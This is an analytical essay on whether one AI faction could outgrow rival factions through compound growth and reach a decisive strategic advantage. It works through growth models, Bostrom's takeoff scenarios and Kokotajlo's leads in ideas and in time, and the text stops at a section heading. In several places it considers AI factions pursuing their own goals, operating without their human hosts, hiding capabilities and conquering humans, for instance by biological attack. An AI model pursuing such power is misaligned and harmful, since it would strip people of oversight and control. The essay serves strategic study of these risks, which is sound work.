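# Whether Compound Growth Would Let One AI Faction Outgrow Its Rivals

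## What would it mean for one AI faction to outgrow the others?

Several advanced AI systems with different goals may one day coexist, each with its own computers, money and helpers. Writers on AI strategy have long disagreed about whether such a world would stay divided or come to be dominated by one power. One group of AI systems could become dominant through growth alone. If it expanded a little faster than its rivals for long enough, it might become too large for them to hold in check, without winning a war or needing further luck. Whether this would happen depends largely on how a group's growth contributes to its further growth and how quickly rivals can copy what the leader has learnt.

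Suppose three AI factions, A, B and C, are equally strong. None can defeat the other two together, so if one attacked another, the victim would ally with the third. Humans are weaker than any of the three but hope to benefit from their rivalry, since each faction has a reason to bid for human help, report on what the others are plotting, and behave well enough that people do not side with its enemies. This hope depends on any two factions being able to beat the third.

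If A instead grows slightly faster than B and C, the two could still beat it together at first, and A's advantage may be hard to see. But if the advantage lasts, A eventually matches B and C combined. Some time later it outweighs B, C and the humans combined, and then it has little need to bargain with anyone.

### The faction and what it accumulates

An AI faction is a group of AI systems that pursue a common goal and pool their resources, with or without human allies. Capability alone does not make AI systems a faction. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Katja Grace pointed out that all the copies of one AI program could together exceed the rest of humanity in capability and still dominate nobody, because different owners would direct different copies. Ten thousand copies of a model would be a faction if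 they worked towards one end and shared their earnings, but not if a company had sold tailored versions to ten thousand customers.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes the closest concept in the older literature, the "superorganism". A whole brain emulation would be software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. A superorganism would be a group of related emulations, each willing to be deleted for the sake of the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy whose loyalty it had tested, run duplicates of it for a short time, and replace them with fresh ones before experience changed their values.

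That is an extreme case, and the recipe preserves the goal only while the group keeps running the same saved mind. This matters for growth because a faction that wants a better mind has to alter the old one or train a new one. If the successor has other goals, the faction has created a rival. Shulman described a version of this danger, in which competition could push superorganisms into alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values.

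A faction's resources differ in what they do and how quickly they can be gained or lost. The number of chips determines how many AI copies it can run at once. Software determines how much useful work each chip does, and a thief can copy all of it overnight. Money can buy the other resources as long as someone will sell them. Machinery (power plants, factories, robots) takes time to build and can't be sent over a network. Allies can double a faction's strength in an afternoon, but they can leave just as quickly.

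A faction's "size" combines all this into one number, and the weights in that number can shift. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a case, which he thought not too likely, where AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of what matters to most of it. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could then have 90 per cent without growing at all.

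### Growth rate, doubling time and share

The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. Something that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years. For continuous growth at rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or roughly 0.69 / *g*. A faction's share is its size divided by the total size of all factions.

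Factions' shares change only when their growth rates differ. If A, B and C each start with a third and all double every ten months, each still holds a third after a century. A faction that starts out larger keeps its larger share but doesn't add to it by growing at the same rate as the others. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with national economies. American output is about eight times British output, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight.

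If A doubles every 10 months and B and C double every 11, A grows by about 130 per cent a year and its rivals by about 113 per cent. After *t* months the ratio of A to either rival is 2^(*t*/10 − *t*/11) = 2^(*t*/110), so the ratio doubles every 110 months.

| Months | Doublings of A | Doublings of B and of C | A compared with B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 × | 33% |
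| 110 | 11 | 10 | 2 × | 50% |
| 220 | 22 | 20 | 4 × | 67% |
| 330 | 33 | 30 | 8 × | 80% |
| 440 | 44 | 40 | 16 × | 89% |

A needs about nine years to match its rivals combined and almost 37 to approach nine tenths of the total. The number of doublings matters more than the number of years, and Shulman cites economic models in which an economy of emulations doubles every few weeks or faster. With doubling times of ten and eleven weeks, A would match the other two combined after 110 weeks, a little over two years.

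The amount of growth the table assumes is a bigger problem for the idea of slow outgrowing. By the time A draws level with B and C combined, each of them has grown 1,024-fold, and by 220 months each has grown about a millionfold. Such a small edge lets A outgrow them only if there is room for that much growth. A would need much less room with a larger edge. If A doubled every 10 months and the others every 20, A would match their combined size after 20 months, when each of them had doubled only once.

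The table shows a runaway lead, meaning that one faction's size relative to its rivals keeps rising through growth alone. This example assumes that A's edge persists, but real edges can fade when their causes do.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A faction that has caught up with its rivals cannot necessarily dictate to them. Bostrom calls the stronger position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project in that position could, if it chose to, suppress its competitors and form a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

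In his account, the outcome depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts and how much time separates the front-runner from the next project. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. If it lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project almost certainly finishes before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it together, possibly without any getting far enough ahead to outgrow the rest. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible. *The Polarity Problem* makes the same comparison with AI systems themselves as the rivals, comparing how fast the first power-seeking system gains power with how long the next one takes to arise.

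To get a sense of realistic lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union raced, including the fission bomb, satellite launches and intercontinental missiles. The follower trailed by very roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Lags like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six weapons and space programmes are a weak basis for guessing at the lag between AI projects. Bostrom thought large software projects were a closer analogy, but found it hard to give precise lags for them because software usually arrives in instalments.

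He also worked through a case in which both projects are in takeoff at once and one still wins. The takeoff lasts a year, and the front-runner is six months ahead. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and only three more to finish. The front-runner therefore reaches strong superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The gap in capability between them, which seemed harmless while progress was slow, becomes enormous because the leader enters the fast stretch first.

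The example depends on progress speeding up sharply after the crossover, which readers have disputed. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the reading guide, calls the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial arguments and disagrees with it.

### Outgrowing and conquering

A faction can reach a decisive strategic advantage without harming anybody. Forethought stresses that the country leading in AI might outgrow the rest economically without aggression or breaking any international norm. The losers need not become poorer. In the table, B and C are a thousand times their original size when A becomes larger than the two combined.

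An AI faction does not have to outgrow its rivals to conquer them. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, argued that a fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, particularly where attack is easier than defence. He imagined an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and production. Such an AI could defeat humans with far fewer total resources. The example applies only partly to rival AI factions, because a plague would not harm software. An attacker would have to target their computers or electricity instead.

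The two routes also affect each other. B and C can see A's share rising and may attack while they still outweigh it. In the same discussion under Grace's post, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. Growth can also make conquest possible. Shulman noted that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others. Forethought deliberately sets military intervention aside, so its conclusions concern economic growth and leave open whether anyone would let that growth continue.

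The rivalry could also end in a treaty. Bostrom thought several superintelligent powers might merge into a singleton by agreement, provided they could verify compliance and settle how to divide the gains. A faction that expects to outgrow the others has less reason to sign, unless it fears an attack in the meantime.

### Do leads compound or wear away?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, sets out two opposed expectations. On one view advanced AI will transform economies but will spread, as earlier technologies did. Rivals invest and imitate, and only the speed of convergence is in doubt. On the other view AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let a leader entrench itself for good. (The title is Sytsma's term for a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap.)

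If machines can do nearly all work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth compounds. Forethought argues that growth would also speed up with size, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. If so, A's edge in the table would need no outside cause. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could become dominant even if progress is gradual, though he later withdrew an important step of the argument.

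Christiano argued the opposing case in a guest contribution to Grace's guide. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to offset its size. It usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

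The historical record mostly supports Christiano. The American monopoly on the fission bomb lasted four years, though by Bostrom's account China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand. But by Christiano's arithmetic, the leader needs a smaller gain the more it starts with. A project with a trillion dollars would need only a tenfold gain, and a faction that starts with a third of everything would need much less. Christiano also agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

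Much of the dispute is about whether followers can keep using what the leader discovers. Bostrom compared imitation to a headwind that slows the front-runner, but added that a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. Similarly, a follower whose technology is too primitive may be unable to apply the leader's latest advances even when it can read about them.

### Why countries and firms are imperfect stand-ins

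Almost all the models concern countries or firms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is about the balance of power between nations. Forethought models countries and adds a short appendix on a single company. Sytsma models two competing economies, assumes that their AI systems work reliably, and leaves out misuse, failures of alignment (AI systems with goals their makers did not intend) and loss of control. Those assumptions rule out an AI faction with its own goals. The growth arithmetic still applies to such a faction, but several facts about countries and firms do not.

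The plainest difference between an AI faction and a country is that the faction can copy its workers. A country that wants more engineers has to raise and educate them, which takes a generation, while a faction with one good AI engineer can make more by copying a file, and the copies are already trained. Its workforce is then limited by hardware. Shulman expected emulations in a competitive market to multiply until the price of computing had risen to meet their falling wages. Copying also helps thieves. Someone who steals a firm's blueprints still needs people who can use them, but someone who steals an AI system gets the workforce too and needs only chips to run it.

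A faction may also stay united more easily than a state or a firm. Bostrom argued that bureaucracy and disloyalty limit how much human organisations gain from being larger, while the parts of an AI system need not have their own preferences, and no disgruntled employee can take its secrets to a competitor. In Forethought's analysis, the leading country has trouble keeping its technology at home largely because its own companies compete to sell it abroad. A faction with one goal could turn down such sales and reinvest nearly everything it earns in growth. This advantage depends entirely on AI systems staying loyal to a common goal, and it is uncertain how far they would.

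A and B might also descend from the same original model and have different goals because of later training. Shulman distinguished improvements that suit only one emulation from those that also work on unrelated ones, and thought the first kind gives a superorganism the greater cumulative advantage. Even the first kind might transfer between models this closely related. B could then adopt A's discoveries more easily than one country adopts another's, and A's lead would be harder to keep. This is an inference from Shulman's argument about emulations and is not based on measurements.

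Finally, a state has territory, courts and an army from the start, while an AI faction probably begins on computers that someone else owns, powered by a grid that humans run. Growth models generally assume that each actor keeps what it produces and decides how much of it to reinvest. A country can do that, but a faction may first have to persuade its hosts to let it, or find a way to operate without them.

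## When does a small lead widen by itself?

In the example of A, B and C, A grew slightly faster than the others for no stated reason. One possible reason is that it was larger. Suppose that a faction's output, *Y*, grows according to the law

*dY/dt* = *k* × *Y*^(1 + *e*)

The constant *k* reflects how efficiently the faction turns resources into growth and its reinvestment rate, the share of its output it spends on further growth. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *k* × *Y*^*e*. If *e* is zero, the faction grows exponentially at the constant rate *k*, whatever its size. If *e* is positive, the growth rate rises as the faction gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last, which is called superexponential growth. If *e* is negative, the growth rate falls as the faction gets larger.

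Now let a leader *L* and a follower *F* obey this law with the same *k* and the same *e*, each growing only from its own resources. The ratio *L*/*F* changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates:

*k* × (*L*^*e* − *F*^*e*)

Since *L* is larger than *F*, this difference has the same sign as the exponent *e*. So the lead widens when *e* is positive, stays constant when *e* is zero and shrinks when *e* is negative.

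The law has a longer history in chemistry than in AI strategy. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) recounts that in 1986 chemists found a short piece of DNA that copied itself with an *e* of −0.5, because some of the copies stuck together and stopped producing more. The paper also proposes using the law for bank interest. At 5 per cent, ordinary compound interest multiplies any sum by 148 in a century. With *e* at only −0.01, one euro would grow 132-fold and a billion euros 54-fold.

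### Sixty against forty

Suppose the leader starts at 60 and the follower at 40. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the follower reaches 4,000 when the leader reaches 6,000, and the leader still has 60 per cent of the total.

If *e* is 1, the law has the solution *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size. Forethought uses this equation to show how a large country could outgrow a small one. By the time the leader has grown from 60 to 6,000, the follower has grown only from 40 to about 118, and the leader holds 98 per cent of the total.

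This happens because, under this equation, 1/*Y* falls by the same amount each year for both factions, so the difference between 1/40 and 1/60, which is 1/120, never changes. When the leader reaches 6,000, 1/*F* equals 1/6,000 + 1/120, so *F* is about 118. However large the leader becomes, the follower stays below 120.

Most of the divergence comes late. If the leader starts by growing at 6 per cent a year, the follower starts at 4 per cent. After a little over eight years they stand at 120 and 60, and the leader's share of the total has risen only from 60 to 67 per cent. After 15 years they stand at 600 and 100, and the leader passes 6,000 a year and a half later.

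Two months after that, the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is physically impossible. The law can describe growth for a time, but *e* has to fall to zero or below as a faction nears its limits. Forethought notes that a leader at the limits of technology would stop growing and others would catch up. So even a 90 per cent share could be temporary, unless the leader had used it to claim resources the others could no longer get, such as most of the solar energy available in space.

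An *e* of 1 is also a strong assumption. The results are much less dramatic when *e* is small:

| *e* | Follower's size when the leader reaches 6,000 | Leader's share at that point | Growth the leader needs to hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5,782 | 51% | never holds 90% |
| 0 | 4,000 | 60% | never holds 90% |
| 0.1 | 3,179 | 65% | about 55 million-fold |
| 0.25 | 1,876 | 76% | about 2,200-fold |
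| 1 | 118 | 98% | 16-fold |

When *e* is −0.5, the absolute gap still grows, from 20 to 218, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.04. When *e* is 0.1, the leader has a runaway lead in principle, but it would probably run out of room to grow long before the lead mattered.

A faction with a head start can also lose to a better-managed rival. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) reviews what happens when competitors have different values of *k*. Under exponential growth, the one with the higher *k* always wins eventually, whatever the starting sizes. When *e* is 1, the winner is the one with the larger product of *k* and starting size. The follower at 40 could then overtake the leader at 60 only if its *k* were more than one and a half times as high. With *e* at 0.1, an advantage in *k* of just over 4 per cent would be enough. So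 if returns increase only weakly, a slightly more efficient or more frugal follower can beat a much larger leader.

### A constant difference in growth rates

A lead can also widen when *e* is zero, as A's did, provided the leader's *k* stays higher. This might happen because the leader has a method that rivals cannot copy or is more willing to reinvest. The ratio grows as exp(*d* × *t*), where *d* is the difference in growth rates and *t* is the time. If two factions start level, *d* has to be ln 100 / 20, or about 0.23, for a hundredfold gap to open in 20 years. This means the ratio has to rise by about 26 per cent a year. If the follower grows by 3 per cent a year, the leader has to grow by about 30 per cent.

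Suppose instead that the leader's growth rate is a tenth higher than the follower's, as A's was. A hundredfold gap takes about 2,300 years to open if the follower grows at 2 per cent a year, but only five and a half years if it doubles every month. The follower doubles about 66 times in either case, so lack of room to grow is as severe a problem here as it was for A, B and C.

### Where increasing returns come from

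A faction that builds a copy of a factory, with the same machines and number of workers, should get twice the output. Economists call this the replication argument. If a faction can accumulate everything the factory needs, replication alone makes *e* zero.

Ideas can give a faction increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs it can accumulate more than doubles its output. The economist Paul Romer, in papers published in 1986 and 1990, built theories of growth on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same design as the first. If a faction doubles both its factories and its research staff, output doubles from the extra factories and rises further because of the better designs.

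Early models of this kind implied that a country with more researchers would grow at a permanently faster rate. Charles Jones showed in 1995 that this did not fit the American record, because the country had put more and more into research without growing any faster. In the models that he and others developed in response, ideas get harder to find, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology takes more research than the one before. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, 2023).

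Ideas that get harder to find lower *e*, but they don't necessarily bring it down to zero. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, wrote output as *A* × *K*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything a society can accumulate, including AI workers. In their model returns are increasing if

λ/φ + β > 1

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to research effort, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/φ is roughly the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues put it at about 0.32 for the American economy. If β is 1, as the replication argument suggests, doubling every input eventually multiplies output by about 2.5. Returns would stop increasing only if β fell to 0.68.

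In the growth law, those figures correspond to an *e* of roughly a quarter to a third. If *e* is a quarter, the leader that started with 60 per cent would hold 76 per cent after growing a hundredfold. A single estimate from one country's history is weak evidence about AI factions, whose returns in AI research may be quite different. But it suggests the intermediate rows of the table deserve more attention than the last one.

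Human economies have not grown this way for more than a century, because extra output no longer leads to more workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that it once did. For most of history, better ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 per cent. The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown fairly steadily at about 2 per cent a year. If AI systems could do human work well enough, output could buy more of them, and the loop would start again.

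Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones formalized this in a paper that first appeared in 2017, treating AI as the latest stage in the history of automation. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over every task in both production and research. But if even a few essential tasks cannot be automated, they can limit growth however good machines become at everything else. People on both sides of the argument about explosive growth cite this paper.

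### Would growth really explode?

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu later used the same definition. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century were about even. Davidson called it plausible but far from certain. In a survey he discusses, all the experts thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 per cent a year until 2100, though the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

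Growth can be explosive in this sense without widening anyone's lead. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments assumes no technological progress and constant returns. They estimate that the computing needed to do one person's work might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output in machines and AI workers could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. But *e* would stay at zero, so two factions growing this way would keep their shares. Automation could also cause a large one-off jump in output, which would give the first faction to jump a lead but would not make that lead keep growing. The dispute over explosive growth therefore matters for a runaway lead mainly where it concerns increasing returns.

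The most developed doubt is about bottlenecks, scarce inputs that limit output however plentiful the others are. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them weak links. Their model has a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, for how well an abundance of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can replace another completely. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share *s* of the economy, output would rise by a factor of

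(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3, the value the two economists prefer. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by just under a fifth if σ were 0.3, but would more than triple output if σ were 0.75.

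Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed over the same parameter, σ. Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50 per cent. Davidson replied that output would quadruple if σ were two thirds, a standard value. He added that AI systems that had exhausted the gains in one area could turn to the next bottleneck, for instance by designing robots or doing medical research. Under either estimate, growth would still be limited unless productivity also rose without limit in the other half of the tasks.

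Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulated what happens as machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. They summarise the returns in a number, Φ. In a simplified version of their model, output grows in proportion to output raised to the power Φ, which is the growth law again with *e* equal to Φ − 1. They ran the model twice:

| Machines improve as fast as in | Φ | Implied *e* | Outcome |
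|---|---|---|---|
| American private business since 1950 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| The computer industry | 2.06 | 1.06 | Output becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

A 60 to 40 lead would turn into near-total dominance with *e* at 1.06 and slowly shrink with *e* at −0.05. The simplified version is a rough guide to the full model, in which weak links delay the explosion by well over a decade. The economists also describe their numbers as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". A Φ of 0.95 is so close to 1 that a modest error could change the sign of *e*.

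Past growth may also fail to show whether a small lead will widen. In the run calibrated to private business, the two economists compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and ends up very slow in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. If AI factions developed in the same way, their shares could stay nearly constant for a long time and then diverge quickly once machines had taken over the last essential tasks.

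Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model omits much of what is distinctive about AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so research cannot concentrate on the worst bottlenecks, and AI that improves AI is no different from any other invention. It also leaves out digital workers, which investors could multiply by buying more hardware. Coey concedes that suggesting additions is far easier than building a better model. But the missing digital workers matter a great deal here, because slow growth in human labour is the main constraint on output in the simulations.

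Economic history gives the sceptics some support, because whatever people learn to make cheaply comes to count for less in total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's point that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2 per cent. Benjamin Jones gives farming as another example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent.

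This second example may not carry over to an AI faction. National output values goods by what people will pay, and people soon have enough corn. A faction that wanted mainly chips, power and factories would have no reason to stop wanting more of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay argues that production ultimately needs human consumers, and that owners who spent everything on building more capital would find no market for what it produced. But a faction that used its own output to expand would not need a market. Davidson distinguishes output for humans from output that includes what AI systems and robots consume, and thinks the latter could grow by 30 per cent a year for longer.

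The same essay argues that increasing returns in one part of an economy may not carry over to the whole. A pizzeria's sales may pay for better methods, which bring more sales, but eventually its customers want hamburgers instead, and the economy as a whole gains no increasing returns from the pizzeria's success. Likewise, New York may benefit from attracting talented people while the places they leave suffer. These are good reasons to doubt that world output will explode, but weaker reasons to doubt that one faction could outgrow another. The pizzeria might still drive every other pizzeria out of business, and New York's gain at the expense of other places would widen its lead over them.

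Benjamin Jones also expects resistance from workers and owners who stand to lose their livelihoods, and doubts that societies could replace their infrastructure fast enough. He points out that growth has never risen by anything close to 30 percentage points. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed growth of 3 per cent a year for the same reason. He thought resistance could cause significant delay, but that if even one region allowed full automation, either others would follow or that region would come to dominate world output. His argument depends on a region being able to grow explosively largely by itself.

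### Own size or pooled size

The 60 to 40 example makes the same assumption, since each faction's growth depends only on its own size. Suppose instead that the two factions trade freely and use all of each other's ideas. Both then grow at the same rate, *k* × (*L* + *F*)^*e*, so the ratio stays at 60 to 40 however large *e* is, even while both grow explosively. Forethought accepts this objection for countries and concludes that the larger trading bloc, rather than the larger country, would grow faster.

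Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose each faction's growth depends on its own size plus a fraction *s* of the other's. When *e* is 1, the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by *k* × (1 − *s*) × (*L* − *F*). If *s* is 0.9, the difference is a tenth of what it would be if the factions were isolated.

Increasing returns come largely from ideas, and ideas give increasing returns only because many can use them at once. When one copy in a faction makes a discovery, all the others can use it immediately, but so can a rival that learns of it. The leader's size therefore helps it grow faster than its rivals only to the extent that it can keep its discoveries to itself and expand without trading on terms that help them grow just as fast.

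## How large a capability gap does a lead of a few months become?

A faction three months behind the leader may be nearly its equal or hopelessly outclassed. It depends on how much the leader grew in those three months. The calendar lead, *T*, is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader's capability doubled every *D* months during that time, it doubled *T*/*D* times, so the capability gap (the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's) is

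2^(*T*/*D*)

| Calendar lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × | 1.4 × | 2 × |
| 3 months | 1.2 × | 1.4 × | 1.7 × | 2.8 × | 8 × |
| 6 months | 1.4 × | 2 × | 2.8 × | 8 × | 64 × |
| 12 months | 2 × | 4 × | 8 × | 64 × | 4,096 × |

Halving the doubling time squares the gap.

A gap can therefore widen while the calendar lead stays the same. If two factions follow the same growth law and each grows only from its own resources, the follower repeats the leader's path at a fixed delay, whatever the value of *e*. In the 60 to 40 example with *e* at 1, the follower starts eight years and four months behind, and the leader is 1.5 times as large. Fifteen years later the delay is the same, but the leader is six times as large because its doubling time has fallen. A, by contrast, grew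 at a higher rate than B throughout, so its calendar lead also lengthened, reaching ten months by month 110.

### Which quantity is doubling?

The formula needs a doubling time, and each measure of AI progress has its own, so a three-month lead gives different ratios in time horizon, effective compute and revenue. The "time horizon" is the length of coding task that an AI can complete. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the chips doubles it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, first predicted when AI would automate coding by using the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would require.

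A faction's lead in research inputs can also produce a smaller lead in research output. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that consider pausing AI development. Installed computing power doubles every six months in the model, but quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. A country six months ahead therefore has twice its rival's computing power but only 1.4 times the research capacity.

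A ratio of effective compute is an even poorer measure of relative power. A faction with eight times its rival's effective compute might run eight times as many copies of the same AI, or one somewhat better AI, but it would not have eight times the electricity, factories or allies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), criticise people who seem to expect some level of AI to give a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. They argue that development may be more continuous, with no single decisive step. People could also underestimate a lead, as in Sotala's example of an AI that excels only at biological attack.

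Rivals may also misjudge *T*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. In the model, a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. If A and B have released equally good systems but A has an unreleased one that is three months more advanced, B will think they are level. If capability doubles every two months, A is actually 2.8 times as capable.

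### Thirty years at industrial speed

In 2019, Kokotajlo made an argument about how long a lead would have to be to become decisive. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. People call this a soft or gradual takeoff, though it would still be quick. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the gradual view as one in which takeoff would last years and leave time to observe and adapt.

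Kokotajlo rated the military strength of countries on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight with aircraft 30 years older, a modern squadron could shoot down as many as it had ammunition for. No state ever had such a lead over its contemporaries, because several great powers advanced together and kept each other in check. But if one had pulled 30 years ahead, he thought, it could have taken over the world. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough.

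To explain how a project could get and keep such a lead, Kokotajlo imagined projects that can all use every public innovation, plus whatever each has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secrets can use the most innovations, so its lead over the runner-up grows, even if the rest of the world innovates faster in total. He did not expect spying to speed up as much as technology, since it would still depend on people and institutions. Even with Soviet spies inside the American fission bomb project, the American monopoly lasted four years.

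In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing when one of them is a year ahead. Leaks and sales narrow the lead to six months, which he says is by then equal to 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year standard only towards the upper end. He put the chance that a single project would get far enough ahead to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

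Readers questioned the 30-year figure. One thought that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would run out of fuel and munitions because the economy of 1910 could not supply them. Another pointed out that the figure was based on countries, which are already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year controls about a hundred-thousandth of world output and would need about 17 doublings to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo agreed that the figure should depend on size, but cited Cortés, who ruled Mexico three years after landing there with a tiny fraction of its population and wealth.

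### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused leads measured in hoarded ideas with leads measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas are a lead of only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

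Whether the leading project can widen its lead depends on where its new ideas come from. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the leader has more to build on and discovers new ideas faster, so its lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate from rest at 3 metres per second squared, they are 22.5 metres apart four seconds after the first car starts and 76.5 metres apart after ten, though the second car is still three seconds behind.

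He thought it more realistic that a leading project would discover perhaps 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and take the rest from public research. In the car comparison, most of the acceleration then comes from a strong wind pushing both cars equally. Suppose a leader has 1,300 ideas and a follower has 1,000. After progress speeds up tenfold, both gain 900 public ideas a year, while the leader adds 100 of its own and the follower adds 90.

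| | Before the speed-up | Three years into it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's ideas | 1,300 | 4,300 |
| Follower's ideas | 1,000 | 3,970 |
| Difference | 300 | 330 |
| Ratio | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| Time the follower needs to make up the difference | 3 years | 4 months |

The leader's lead has grown by 30 ideas but shrunk by almost nine tenths in time. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

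His original argument kept *T* fixed while *D* fell, which makes the gap, 2^(*T*/*D*), grow enormously. That is right for a leader whose acceleration comes entirely from its own work. If the acceleration comes from research that everybody shares, *T* falls along with *D*, and the gap hardly changes.

The review leaves some room for a decisive lead. Kokotajlo thought a corporation that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. A reader suggested that hoarding would get easier if technology sped up and spying did not. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. Another reader thought the essay's central claim survived. Kokotajlo accepted that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive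 advantage, but said his argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Do ideas or time matter more for winning?

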